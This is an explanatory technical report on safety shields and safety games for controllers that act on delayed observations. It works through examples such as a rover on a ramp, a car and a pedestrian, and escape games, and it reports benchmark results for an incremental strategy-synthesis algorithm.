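# Safety shields for agents that act on delayed observations

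## Shields, safety games and what delay changes

A safety shield is a program that sits between an agent and the system it controls. It checks each proposed action against a formal safety rule. If the action could lead to a violation, immediately or later, the shield blocks it or substitutes a safe one. The agent can be a hand-written controller or a neural network too large to verify. The shield stays small because its designers model only what affects safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone, for which the model can leave out the temperature and even the destination.

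Most shields are designed on the assumption that the system's current state is known when the check is made. In a physical system it rarely is, because cameras, computers and radio links all add delay, so the newest state that reaches the shield is already old. A delay-resilient shield guarantees safety for every delay up to a stated maximum.

The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues (2015) wanted to enforce a few critical properties on circuits too complex to verify as a whole. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a phase before green passes from one road to the other. If the controller gives green to both roads, the shield turns the farm road's light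 red and leaves the highway's alone. Bloem and colleagues required a shield to guarantee correctness (the circuit and shield together always obey the rules) and minimum interference (the shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as possible). They also required it to correct a bad output in the same time step, without knowing what comes next, which is reasonable inside a circuit.

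### Before or after the choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the actions that are safe in the current state, and the agent picks from it. With a post-shield, the agent picks freely, and the shield either passes the choice on or replaces it with a corrective action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write the pre-shield as a function from states to sets of actions and the post-shield as a function from a state and a proposed action to a single action. The user of their software decides whether the replacement is a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

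Neither form is better in general. A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm, but the algorithm must accept a mask of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that it can disrupt learning. When the shield replaces an action, the agent learns to associate the reward with the action it proposed, unless the trainer credits the reward to the action that the shield let through. Their own demonstration used a pre-shield for an agent learning to fly a delivery drone in a grid world. The shield's model assumed that a second drone was trying to hit it. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent. The shield had access to both drones' positions at every step.

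### The safety game

The designer has to look ahead to know which actions are safe, and the standard tool for this is a safety game. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, define it on a finite graph. Each state belongs to either the agent or the environment, and the two take turns moving. Every state has at least one move out of it. Each of the agent's actions leads to exactly one next state, while a move by the environment may lead to any of several. The agent loses as soon as play reaches an unsafe state and wins if play continues forever without reaching one.

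The "environment" is everything the agent does not control, such as wind, other drivers or a pedestrian. The game treats these as an opponent, even though none of them need be hostile, and gives a freak gust the same weight as a likely one. A winning strategy for the agent must work against every behaviour of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this can be overly conservative, but it provides an absolute guarantee, relative to the model. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it.

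The solution runs backwards from disaster. Let L₀ be the set of unsafe states. To get from Lᵢ to Lᵢ₊₁, add

- every environment state with at least one move into Lᵢ, and
- every agent state from which all available actions lead into Lᵢ.

The graph is finite, so this process eventually stops adding states and yields a final set L. The environment can force a violation from any state in L, and the agent can stay safe forever from every other state. The computation takes time linear in the size of the graph.

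Suppose a rover is on a gravel ramp that ends in a drop. Its position is its distance from the edge, which ranges from 4 m, where there is a wall behind it, to 0 m, where it has gone over. In each round, the rover backs up a metre, stays, or advances a metre. Then either the gravel holds or the rover slides one metre towards the edge. At 1 m, the ramp is too steep for the rover to back up.

The computation starts from 0 m. The state at 1 m with the gravel to move goes into L, because a slide takes the rover over the edge. At 1 m with the rover to move, the rover cannot back up, staying leads to the state just added, and advancing drives it off the edge, so this state goes in too. Then 2 m with the gravel to move goes in, because a slide leads to 1 m with the rover to move. But 2 m with the rover to move stays out, because the rover can back up to 3 m and the gravel can at worst return it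 to 2 m, where it can back up again. No further state qualifies, so the computation stops.

The table gives, for each position at the start of a round, where the rover may stand at the end of it.

| Metres to the edge | Back up | Stay | Advance | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 or 3 | 4 or 3 | 3 or 2 | all three |
| 3 | 4 or 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 | back up, stay |
| 2 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 or 0 | back up |
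| 1 | impossible | 1 or 0 | 0 | none |

The last column gives the maximally permissive strategy, which allows, in every agent state outside L, each action that leads to a state outside L. No winning strategy can allow more, because an action into L gives the environment a forced win. An action that stays outside L always leaves the agent a way to go on. Advancing from 3 m shows why the look-ahead matters. In the worst case the rover ends that round at 1 m, still on the ramp, but no action can then prevent a second slide from carrying it off.

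Both kinds of shield now only have to look up the entry in the last column. A pre-shield gives the agent that entry. A post-shield checks whether the proposed action is in the entry and, if it is not, substitutes one that is. Cano's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proves that no correct shield interferes less than one built this way. The pre-shield with this property is unique, and post-shields with it can differ only in the replacements they choose.

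This depends on the rule being a safety rule, one that forbids something. The thesis gives a counterexample with two actions, a and b, and the requirement that a must occur at least once. If a shield never forces a, some agent can play b forever. If it forces a at some step, it overrides an agent that would have played a on its own one step later. So this requirement has no least interfering correct shield, although correct agents exist.

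To use the table, the shield needs only the rover's current position. How the rover got to 3 m makes no difference. This is a general result for safety games with full information, and Chen and colleagues infer from it that such games depend on the controller being able to see the present state and react to it at once.

### Taking an old state for the current one

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), which introduced delay-resilient shields, attributes delay to collecting, processing and transmitting data. All three cause delay in cooperative driving, where cars share their positions by radio. The radio protocols limit how often a car may send certain messages because bandwidth is scarce, and a vision system needs time to work out an obstacle's position from an image.

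Suppose the rover's shield receives each position one round late. The newest report reads 4 m, and the rover has advanced since then. It is now at 3 m, or at 2 m if the gravel slid. A shield that looks up the row for 4 m will allow all three actions. But at 2 m, advancing can send the rover over the edge within the same round, and staying can bring it to 1 m, from which there is no way back. Only backing up is safe at both possible positions.

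The shield can avoid the mistake by working out every position the rover may be in and allowing only actions that are safe in all of them. With a delay of one round, there are always two possible positions after the first move, at best 4 m and 3 m, and advancing is unsafe at 3 m. The rover can still stay on the ramp for ever, but after its first move it can never safely advance again. Without delay, it could advance every time it stood at 4 m.

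The same error can be measured in metres for a car and a pedestrian. In the model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, time runs in steps of half a second, the car speeds up or brakes at 2 m/s², and a pedestrian can move 1 m per step in any direction. A state is unsafe if the car is within 5 m of a pedestrian ahead of it and moving faster than 2 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s needs 4 seconds and 24 m to brake to 2 m/s, and in that time the pedestrian may come 8 m closer. With the 5 m margin, the car has to start braking while the gap is still 37 m.

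Suppose the observations arrive one second late and the newest one shows a gap of 50 m. Another half-second of coasting uses up at most 6 m and would leave 44 m, so a shield that treats 50 m as the current gap approves it. But in the second since that observation, the car has covered 10 m and the pedestrian perhaps 2 m, so the true gap may be 38 m. In that case, braking at once slows the car to 2 m/s with 6 m to spare. If the car coasts for one more step, the gap shrinks to 32 m, and braking uses all of it, so the car reaches the pedestrian. The next observation shows 44 m, and the shield approves coasting again. It orders braking only when the observed gap is 38 m. The true gap is then 26 m, and the car is still moving at more than 4 m/s when it hits the pedestrian.

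The old observation is wrong by 12 m, and 10 m of that comes from the car's own motion. The shield can correct for this part if it keeps a list of the pending actions, which are the ones chosen since the last observed state. The other 2 m comes from the pedestrian's motion, which the shield can't work out from the car's own records. It has to assume a top speed for the pedestrian and plan for every position the pedestrian could reach at that speed.

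### Late eyes and late hands

So far, only the observations have been delayed. In a car, the brakes also take time to respond, and the computer takes time to calculate the next action. Chen and colleagues show that these delays don't need separate theories when the delay is constant and messages arrive in order.

A state that arises at time t reaches the controller n steps later, at t + n. The controller sends its command at t + n + 1, and the command takes m steps to reach the brakes, so it takes effect at t + n + 1 + m. The delay between state and action therefore depends only on the sum n + m. A car that sees two steps late and brakes one step late responds to each state with the same action at the same moment as a car that sees three steps late and brakes instantly. Neither arrangement gives the pedestrian an advantage, because he cannot read the commands waiting in the car's queue.

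Researchers in reinforcement learning rely on the same fact. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) splits the total delay into observation delay, inference delay (the time the agent takes to decide) and execution delay, then treats the sum as observation delay.

If all the delay is in acting, the brakes spend the first steps carrying out queued actions that someone must preload, because the controller has not yet had time to send any. If all the delay is in observing, the controller must choose the actions for those steps itself, before any observation has reached it. The two cases are equivalent only if the preloaded actions are the ones the controller would have taken without observations.

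Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, define a strategy under delay as a fixed sequence of opening actions paired with a rule that maps the visible part of the play to the next action. The opening has to be safe against everything the environment might do in the meantime, and it has to end where the rule can take over. A car that starts at 10 m/s close to a crossing and must drive its first second blind may have no such opening, however good its rule is after that.

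### Rounds and single moves

The literature counts delay in two ways and writes both as δ. Chen and colleagues and Fränzle and colleagues count single moves, so an action of the agent and the environment's reply count as two. Cano Córdoba and colleagues count whole rounds, as does *Towards Responsible AI*, where Cano remarks that the change is only one of notation. For the car with observations one second old, δ is 2 when counted in rounds and 4 when counted in single moves. In this report, d is the delay in rounds and δ is the delay in single moves, so δ = 2d.

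When the delay δ is an odd number of single moves, the problem is as hard for the agent as with a delay of δ + 1, so a delay of one move is as hard as a delay of a full round. With δ = 3 the agent sees one more move than with δ = 4, but that move is its own action, which it already knew. Chen and colleagues therefore solve the problem for an odd δ as if the delay were δ + 1, and Fränzle and colleagues admit only even values.

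## Reducing a delayed game to an ordinary game

Long before anyone built a shield, mathematicians studied games in which a player must move before seeing the opponent's latest move. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Büchi and Landweber, who called it a "shift" in 1969. In their setting, two players take turns writing letters forever. With a shift of one, the second player must write its i-th letter after seeing only the opponent's first i − 1 letters.

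Suppose both players write 0 or 1 each turn, and the second player wins if it matches its opponent's digit in every turn. Without a delay, the second player sees the digit and copies it. With a delay of one turn, it has to guess, and no strategy guarantees that it always guesses right. But the first player has no winning strategy either, because the guesses may be right every time. This can't occur in an ordinary safety game, where exactly one player always has a winning strategy.

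Tripakis (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication*, studied the same difficulty in networks, where pairs of controllers supervise one plant and exchange delayed messages. In his bounded model, the plant can go through at most k events between the sending of a message and its arrival. Each increase in k makes some previously solvable problems unsolvable. Without a bound, no algorithm can decide in general whether suitable controllers exist. Chen and colleagues also credit Tripakis with observing that the straightforward way to remove a bounded delay from a game enlarges the game graph exponentially in the delay. That construction is still useful because it gives an exact answer and serves as a baseline for faster methods.

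### A queue of pending actions

Since only the total delay matters, the designer can move all of it to the acting side. The agent then sees the current state immediately, but each of its actions takes effect d rounds later. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) does the same for games in real time. The waiting actions form a queue, and if the designer adds this queue to the state, the agent can see the whole state.

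Let S be the set of states of the original game and A the agent's set of actions. A state of the new game is a pair (s, a₁…a_d), where s is in S and a₁…a_d is a queue of actions from A.

- Play begins in an extra state, where the agent fills the whole queue in a single move. The environment answers with an empty move, and play continues from (s₀, a₁…a_d), where s₀ is the original starting state.
- When it is the agent's turn in (s, a₁…a_d), the agent picks an action a. The game executes a₁, the head of the queue, which leads from s to some s′. The new action joins the tail, so the next state is (s′, a₂…a_d a).
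- When it is the environment's turn, it moves from s to any s′ that the original game permits, and the queue stays as it is.
- A pair is unsafe if its original state is unsafe.

The empty move keeps the turns alternating, since s₀ belongs to the agent. A queue may contain an action that is impossible when its turn comes, such as backing up when the rover is at 1 m. The pair then has no move, and the backward computation counts it as lost because no action leads out of the losing set.

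Chen and colleagues prove that the agent can win the original game under delay d exactly when it can win this new game without delay. This is because the agent chooses each action with the same information in both games. In the queue game, it adds the action for round n to the tail of the queue in round n − d, having seen the play up to that round. In the delayed game, it chooses that action in round n, but its newest observation dates from round n − d. The action also takes effect in the same state in both games. The agent can therefore copy any strategy from one game to the other, with the initial queue as its blind opening actions. Both versions of the strategy pass through the same original states, so if one avoids the unsafe states, the other does too.

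The environment is a different matter. In an ordinary game both sides see everything, so here the environment can read the queue, which a real pedestrian cannot. This makes no difference to a guarantee for the agent. A winning strategy has to beat every behaviour, including that of a pedestrian who by pure chance always moves as if he had read the queue. It does affect what a negative answer means. In the matching game, the environment wins the queue version by reading the next guess and writing the other digit, which it has no way of doing in the delayed game. So when the agent loses the queue game, it follows that the agent cannot guarantee safety, but not that the environment can force a violation. (An environment that wrote random digits would defeat the guesser with probability 1, as Chen and colleagues note, but that requires a model with probabilities.)

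The reduction also shows how much the agent has to remember. In an ordinary safety game, the current state is enough to choose a safe action. The current state of the queue game consists of an observed state and d pending actions, so under delay the agent needs only its newest observation and its pending actions, and can discard older observations. *Towards Responsible AI* uses this result in its proof about delayed shields. Among agents that ignore the latest observations, the proof needs to consider only those that use a single observation, the newest they are allowed to see, along with some memory.

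In the gravel ramp example, observations are one round old, so the queue holds one action. Working backwards from the edge gives this table of safe next actions.

| Newest observed position | Pending: back up | Pending: stay | Pending: advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | back up, stay | back up, stay | back up |
| 3 m | back up, stay | back up | none |
| 2 m | back up | none | none |
| 1 m | impossible | none | none |

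No cell contains "advance", because the rover can safely advance only as its first action. A shield for the delayed rover works like the one without delay, except that it looks up its entry by two keys.

### How fast the graph grows

There are |A|^d possible queues, and each original state occurs once with every one of them. The opening adds one starting state and one further state per queue. The new game therefore has

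|S| · |A|^d + |A|^d + 1

states, or roughly |S| times |A|^d.

The size of the reduced game can be checked against the figures Chen and colleagues report for their escape game, in which a robot shares a room with a child and some fixed obstacles and must never touch either. The child moves one square at a time in any of four directions. The robot has nine actions: it either makes two such moves, for example up and then right, or stands still. For a room of 4 by 5 squares, the original game has 360 states and 1,326 transitions. A delay of δ = 3 single moves rounds up to two full rounds, so the queue has two places and 9² = 81 possible contents. This gives 360 × 81 = 29,160 pairs of a state and queue contents. The opening adds 82 states, for a total of 29,242, which matches the paper. The number of transitions also matches. Each original transition occurs 81 times, and the opening adds 81 ways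 to fill the queue and 81 empty moves, for a total of 107,568.

A third round of delay would bring the same small room to 263,170 states and a fourth to about 2.4 million. Running time is as much of a problem as memory. Chen and colleagues' solver, written in Mathematica, needed 0.18 seconds for the room without delay. It took about 34 seconds at both δ = 1 and δ = 2, since both delays lead to the same queue game. At δ = 3 it took 51 minutes to find that the robot has no winning strategy. From one queue length to the next, the graph grew ninefold and the running time ninetyfold. In principle the time should grow in proportion to the graph, so part of the slowdown is due to the prototype.

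The graph grows more slowly with delay when the agent has fewer actions. In the driving model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, the car can only accelerate, brake or coast, so each round of delay multiplies the graph by three, instead of by nine as it would with nine actions. The delay d is measured in rounds, so it also depends on how long a round lasts. If a round lasts half a second, a delay of one second is two rounds and there are 9 possible queues. If the designer shortens the round to a tenth of a second to model the car more accurately, the same delay is ten rounds and there are 59,049 possible queues. The finer model also needs extra states regardless of the delay.

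Storing d actions takes almost no memory while the car is driving. The hard part is preparing, beforehand, a table with an answer for every possible queue.

### Why the last observed state is not enough

Chen and colleagues use a game with three agent states, c₁, c₂ and c₃, and two actions, a and b, to address whether a cleverer reduction could do without the queue. From c₁, action a leads to c₂ and action b leads to c₃. In c₂ only a is safe, and the environment then sends the play to c₁ or c₃. In c₃ only b is safe, and the environment then sends the play to c₁ or c₂.

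Suppose the agent's observations are one round old and the latest is c₁. The play has since moved to c₂ or c₃, depending on the action that was pending. The agent must play a in c₂ and b in c₃. A rule based only on the observation c₁ gives the same action in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. An agent that also remembers its pending action knows whether it is in c₂ or c₃, and wins.

The agent can reconstruct its pending action from the observed play instead of storing it. Fränzle and colleagues give a winning strategy for this game that does this by looking one step further back. If the play reached c₁ from c₂, the agent's own rule must have made it order b for the next round, so it must now be in c₃.

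Some such memory is unavoidable, though. According to Chen and colleagues, nesting triangles of this kind inside one another produces games in which the necessary memory grows exponentially with the delay. Any reduction to an ordinary game must therefore grow similarly in the worst case. Their incremental algorithm has the same worst case as the queue game, but it does less work on many games because it discards lost states before moving on to the next delay.

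### From the queue to a set of possible states

The observed state and the queue of pending actions also determine a predicted state set, which contains every state the game may reach once those actions are carried out in order, allowing for every possible environment move in between. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call it the forward set.

In one of their scenarios, two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights, and the shield controls only one of them. Suppose the newest observation is 1.5 seconds (three rounds) old and shows the other car driving at 10 m/s. If that car has coasted since then, it is now 15 m further on. If it has braked at 2 m/s² the whole time, it has travelled ½ × 2 × 1.5² = 2.25 m less, which puts it 12.75 m further on at 7 m/s. If it has accelerated at the same rate, it is 17.25 m further on at 13 m/s. The car can brake, coast or accelerate in each round, so there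 are 27 possible histories, which end in 23 different combinations of distance and speed (before rounding to the model's grid).

This set must keep each distance paired with its speed. A car can be 17.25 m further on only if it has accelerated throughout, in which case it is doing 13 m/s. A shield that stored separate ranges for distance and speed would also guard against impossible combinations, such as the furthest distance with the lowest speed. It would remain safe but would sometimes brake unnecessarily.

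The range of distances widens with the square of the delay. It is 2 m wide after 1 second, 4.5 m after 1.5 seconds, and 18 m after 3 seconds.

An action is safe under delay only if it is safe in the ordinary sense from every state in the predicted set, because an action that loses from one of those states when the agent sees everything also loses when the agent sees less. On the ramp, this test is sufficient.

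In general, an action that passes the test can still lead to a loss. A safe action must also leave the agent in a position from which it can win with the information it will have at that point. In the queue game, this means that the pair (s′, a₂…a_d a) must lie outside the losing set for every state s′ that the next observation may show.

### The same predicted set, two different answers

In this example, a boat is outside a harbour with an east gate and a west gate, exactly one of which is open. In each round the boat can wait, ring or enter. If it waits, the gates stay as they are. If it rings, the harbour master opens either gate, possibly the one already open, and shuts the other. If it enters, it is in a narrow channel where it cannot stop, and it must steer for one of the gates in the next round. The gates do not move while it is in the channel. The boat is wrecked if it steers for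 the shut gate and safe for good if it steers for the open one.

A boat with current information can enter whenever it likes. Now let its observations be two rounds old, and suppose the newest shows the boat outside with the east gate open. Consider two possible queues:

- The boat rang and then waited.
- The boat waited and then rang.

The predicted set is the same in both cases, with the boat still outside and either gate possibly open. Entering also passes the test above in both cases, because a boat that could see the gates could enter safely whichever one was open.

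If the boat rang and then waited, it can enter. By the time it is in the channel, the next observation shows the gates as the harbour master left them after the ring. They have not moved since, so the boat steers for the open one. If the boat waited and then rang, the next observation shows the gates as they were before the ring. The boat has to steer without knowing which gate is open, because the observation that shows this arrives one round too late. A correct shield must allow the boat to enter in the first case and forbid it in the second, although the last observed state and the predicted set are the same in both.

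The predicted set lists what the agent does not know, but not when it will find out. The order of the actions in the queue provides that timing. Chen and colleagues contrast delay with the older theory of games with imperfect information, where the controller may be unable to tell certain states apart at all but receives the available information without delay. A delayed controller eventually sees every state completely, and how soon it does so determines which actions it can safely take in the meantime.

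With a delay of one round, the predicted set is enough to decide which actions are safe, because the next observation shows the system's current state and so removes all of the present uncertainty. The table for the ramp has six cells with safe actions but only two different predicted sets. If the rover may be at 4 m or 3 m, it can back up or stay, and if it may be at 3 m or 2 m, it has to back up. With a delay of two or more rounds, a shield that is as permissive as possible needs the queue itself, or an equivalent record of which possibilities each coming observation would rule out. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore store the queue and use the predicted set only to choose among corrective actions already known to be safe.

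### Longer and shorter delays

An agent that can win with old observations can also win with fresher ones. Informally, this is because the agent can always wait before using new information. The proof is short, and several later results depend on it.

Let d < d′ be two delays, and suppose the agent has a winning strategy under delay d′. The strategy consists of opening actions a₀, …, a_{d′−1} and a rule f that determines the action for each later round n from the play up to round n − d′. Under delay d, the agent plays as follows.

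- In each round n before round d′, it plays aₙ.
- In each round n from d′ onwards, it applies f to the play up to round n − d′.

The agent can always do this, because in round n it has seen the play up to round n − d, which includes everything up to round n − d′. Every resulting play could also have arisen from the original strategy under delay d′. All of those plays are safe, so the new strategy wins under delay d.

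In *What's to Come is Still Unsure?*, Chen, Fränzle and colleagues argue that a strategy for a longer delay can be used under a shorter one if the player waits out the difference before acting. For example, a shield built for a three-round delay must hold each observation back for two rounds if observations arrive only one round old. Suppose it instead used each observation immediately, together with the last three actions. Two of those actions would already have taken effect in the observed state, so the shield would count them twice, predict the wrong positions, and lose its guarantee.

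It follows that if the agent has no winning strategy at some delay, it has none at any longer delay. The robot in the 4 by 5 room wins with a delay of one round and loses with two, so it also loses with three, and there is no need to build the game for that delay, which has 263,170 states. The same argument applies to each state separately, so the set of controllable states may shrink but never grows as the delay increases. Winning at one delay does not guarantee winning at a longer one. In the matching game, for example, the second player wins only when there is no delay.

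The proof only needs the new strategy to produce plays that the old one could have produced. It does not depend on the rule being a safety rule, so Fränzle and colleagues state the result for any condition on whole plays. In related work, Tripakis found that a controller that works in one of his networks also works in a less nondeterministic one, where fewer things can happen. This no longer holds when he also requires nonblockingness, meaning that the system must always still be able to complete its task. Removing possible events cannot break a rule that only forbids events, but it can remove the events the system needs to complete its task.

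A longer delay therefore never gives the agent more freedom. Under the shorter delay d, the agent can imitate any winning strategy for the longer delay d′, and the imitation also wins. The maximally permissive strategy for d includes the behaviour of every winning strategy, so every play open to the agent under d′ is also open under d. A shield designed for the longest possible delay is thus safe at shorter delays too, provided it holds each observation back until that delay has passed. But it is as strict when delays are short as when they are longest, because it doesn't use the fresher information.

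The three-state game shows why delay restricts the agent's choices. Without delay, an agent in c₁ can choose either action. With observations one round old, it must play b if it came from c₂ and a if it came from c₃. Both actions are still safe in c₁, but an agent leaving c₂ must choose its next action without knowing whether the environment will send it to c₁ or c₃, and only b is safe in c₃.

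## Computing strategies for longer and longer delays, 2018 to 2020

In 2018, Chen and colleagues published an algorithm that starts from the strategy for no delay and adapts it step by step to longer delays, without building the large graph of the queue game. It discards every position from which the agent can no longer win, because a position lost at one delay is also lost at every longer one. In 2020 they showed that the resulting strategies also work in networks that reorder or lose messages. They count delay in single moves, so a delay of 2 is one full round.

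### One move at a time

The algorithm keeps a table that gives, for each observed position and each list of pending actions, the actions the agent may safely choose next. At a delay of 0 there are no pending actions, and the table is the maximally permissive strategy of the ordinary safety game. The algorithm then increases the delay one move at a time, and each step depends on whose move has just become hidden from the agent.

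When the delay becomes odd, that move is the environment's. The agent's newest observation used to be one of its own states, s′. Now it is the environment state s that came before, and the environment may have moved from s to any of several states. The next action has to be safe in all of them, so the algorithm takes the intersection of their entries. Writing ρ for the list of pending actions:

safe(s, ρ) at delay k + 1 = the actions in safe(s′, ρ) at delay k for every s′ that the environment can reach from s.

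Chen and colleagues print the full tables for a room of 4 by 4 squares in their escape game, where the robot has to avoid the child. With the robot at (1, 1) and the child at (2, 3), the child can step to three squares. Seven of the robot's actions are safe if the child steps left or right, but only two if she steps down. With a delay of one move, the robot must choose one of those two.

When the delay becomes even, the move that drops out of sight is the agent's own. The agent knows what it did, so it loses no information and only has to remember one more pending action. If action x leads from s to s′, the entry carries over unchanged:

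safe(s, xρ) at delay k + 1 = safe(s′, ρ) at delay k.

An intersection can be empty. Each state the environment may have moved to then has its own safe actions, but no action is safe in all of them. The agent must never get into this situation, and the last action on its list of pending actions is the one that led there. The algorithm therefore deletes that action from the earlier entries that allowed it. If this empties another entry, the algorithm repeats the procedure from there, working backwards until no more entries become empty. Without this step, the table would contain what Chen and colleagues call "blind alleys", where each action looks safe when the agent chooses it but the agent later runs out of safe actions.

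If the agent has no safe opening left at its starting position, the algorithm stops and reports the delay at which this happened. Otherwise it continues up to the delay the designer asked for, then returns the safe openings and the table.

### The three-state game from delay 0 to delay 3

The three-state game from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. At a delay of 0, both actions are safe in c₁, only a is safe in c₂, and only b is safe in c₃.

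With a delay of one move, the agent's newest observation is the position just after its own last action.

| Newest observation | The environment moves to | Safe actions there | Safe in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after a in c₁ | c₂ | a | a |
| just after b in c₁ | c₃ | b | b |
| just after a in c₂ | c₁ or c₃ | a and b in c₁, b in c₃ | b |
| just after b in c₃ | c₁ or c₂ | a and b in c₁, a in c₂ | a |

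Every row has a safe action, so there is nothing to delete. The agent doesn't need memory yet, because the position it observes already shows which action it took.

With a delay of two moves, the agent observes only the state in which it took that action, and the action is now pending. The last column stays the same. The first row now means that the agent observes c₁ while action a is pending and must choose a. The second row has the same observation but requires the opposite choice, so a strategy without memory fails here.

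With a delay of three moves, the algorithm takes intersections again, this time with one action pending.

| Newest observation | Pending | Safe next action, by where the environment moves | Safe in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after a in c₁ | a | b in c₂ | b |
| just after b in c₁ | b | a in c₃ | a |
| just after a in c₂ | b | b in c₁, a in c₃ | none |
| just after b in c₃ | a | a in c₁, b in c₂ | none |

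The table leaves out pending actions that the agent could never have chosen safely. For example, choosing b just after a in c₁ would make it play b in c₂.

The third row is empty, so the algorithm deletes the choice that leads to it, which is *b* after observing c₂ with *a* pending. That was the only safe choice there. The first row depended on the same choice, so it becomes empty too, and so does the entry for c₁ with *a* pending. In the same way, the fourth row empties the second row and the entry for c₁ with *b* pending. The agent starts in c₁ and now has no safe opening, so the algorithm reports that the agent loses at a delay of 3.

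Playing the game forwards gives the same result. The agent has to choose its first two actions blind. If it plays a and then b, or b and then a, the second action is unsafe. If it plays a twice, it passes through c₂, and the environment sends it to c₁ or c₃. It must choose its third action without knowing which, and only b is safe in both. Playing b moves it from c₁ to c₃, or from c₃ to either c₁ or c₂. The agent still hasn't observed where the environment first sent it, so it needs a fourth action that is safe in both c₃ and c₂, and no such action exists. Opening with b twice fails in the same way, with a and b swapped.

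### Why the algorithm keeps every safe action

The computation carries all the safe actions from one delay to the next, even though the agent needs only one, because an action that is unnecessary at one delay may be essential at the next.

Suppose the algorithm started from a single winning strategy for the three-state game without delay, such as the one Chen and colleagues use to introduce the game. That strategy plays a in c₁ and c₂, and b in c₃. At a delay of one move, the algorithm would look at the position after a in c₂, from which the environment moves to c₁ or c₃. The strategy plays different actions in those two states, so their intersection is empty. The algorithm would then delete a, the only action in c₂, and go on deleting until no opening was left. It would report that the agent loses at a delay of 1, although the agent can win at both 1 and 2. The error arises because the strategy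 omits b in c₁. The agent doesn't need that action without delay, but needs it with delay because only b works in both c₁ and c₃.

Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the table is the maximally permissive winning strategy at every delay the algorithm reaches. The standard theory of safety games establishes this for a delay of 0. To get from one delay to the next, they have to show that the new table is safe and that it includes everything a winning strategy could use.

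Safety is the easier part. An intersection only removes actions, so every play the new table permits was already possible under the old one, which was safe. Deleting the dead ends ensures that the agent always has an action to choose. Recording a pending action doesn't change the possible plays.

For the other part, take any winning strategy for the longer delay. The agent could also use it at the shorter delay by waiting before it uses each observation. The old table is maximally permissive, so it contains every action this strategy chooses, for every state the environment may have moved to. These actions therefore remain after the intersection. They also remain after the deletions, which only remove actions that can leave the agent with no safe action, and a winning strategy never chooses those. So if the algorithm ends up with no opening, no winning strategy exists at that delay.

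In their 2018 theorem, Chen and colleagues claimed only that the result is a winning strategy. The 2020 version adds that it is maximally permissive, which the earlier proof had already shown. Maximal permissiveness hardly matters for a controller, which needs only one safe action at a time. But a shield judges actions proposed by an agent, and with a less permissive strategy it would override some safe ones.

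In the worst case the algorithm does no better than the queue game. Chen and colleagues give a bound on its running time proportional to

δ · |S₀| · |S₁| · |A|^⌊δ/2⌋,

where S₀ is the set of agent states, S₁ the set of environment states and A the set of the agent's actions. The algorithm goes through δ stages. In each stage it may have to compare every environment state with every agent state that could follow it, and do so once for each possible list of pending actions. The number of such lists is the exponential part. Deleting lost positions makes it smaller only in games where delay makes some positions lost. In a game where the agent can win from everywhere, the table keeps an entry for nearly every list.

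### The escape games

Chen and colleagues implemented the algorithm in Mathematica as a tool called DGame. Chen (2021) published the code with logs of its runs in *Synthesizing Controllers for Safety Games under Delayed Information*. The user enters a game graph, a starting state, the unsafe states and a maximum delay. DGame returns either "winning", with a strategy, or "losing", with the delay at which no strategy remained.

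Most of the test games are escape games in rooms of different sizes. In the 4 by 4 room, the robot and the child start in opposite corners, and two squares contain obstacles. Each of the robot's eight moves combines a horizontal and a vertical step, so it always moves diagonally and can reach only half of the squares. The robot can therefore be on 8 squares and the child on 14, and with a flag for whose turn it is, the game has 8 × 14 × 2 = 224 states. Without delay, the robot can survive by circling one of the obstacles, but not from every state. Of the 112 states in which it is the robot's turn, 8 are collisions, and in another 12 the child has the robot trapped.

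Chen and colleagues compared the algorithm with two other methods on a 2.5 GHz Core i7 computer with 8 GB of memory, allowing each run one hour of processor time. The first method builds the queue game and solves it with the same Mathematica code, so this comparison separates the benefit of the new algorithm from the quality of the programming.

The second is SafetySynth, a specialised solver that won a track of the Reactive Synthesis Competition in 2016, 2017 and 2018. SafetySynth is symbolic, so it describes large sets of states with compact logical diagrams instead of listing them one by one. Chen and colleagues gave it the queue game as a circuit description. For this comparison they wanted games that remain winnable at longer delays, so they made the child "stubborn", able to step only left or down.

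The table gives some of the running times in seconds.

| Game | Delay in moves | Result for the robot | Other method | Its time | Incremental algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 2 | wins | queue game | 11.7 | 0.22 |
| 4 by 4 | 3 | loses | queue game | 1,059 | 0.25 |
| 7 by 7 | 2 | wins | queue game | 2,183 | 19.0 |
| 7 by 7 | 3 | loses | queue game | over 3,600 | 52.5 |
| 6 by 6, stubborn | 4 | wins | SafetySynth | 19.7 | 7.5 |
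| 6 by 6, stubborn | 5 | loses | SafetySynth | 655 | 7.6 |
| 7 by 7, stubborn | 4 | wins | SafetySynth | 23.0 | 31.2 |
| 7 by 7, stubborn | 5 | loses | SafetySynth | 2,225 | 33.0 |

The incremental algorithm beat the explicit queue game in every escape game with a delay. At a delay of 3 moves, the queue game produced an answer only for the two smallest rooms. In the largest room, 7 by 8, it ran out of time at a delay of one move, while the incremental algorithm reached a delay of 3 moves in 109 seconds.

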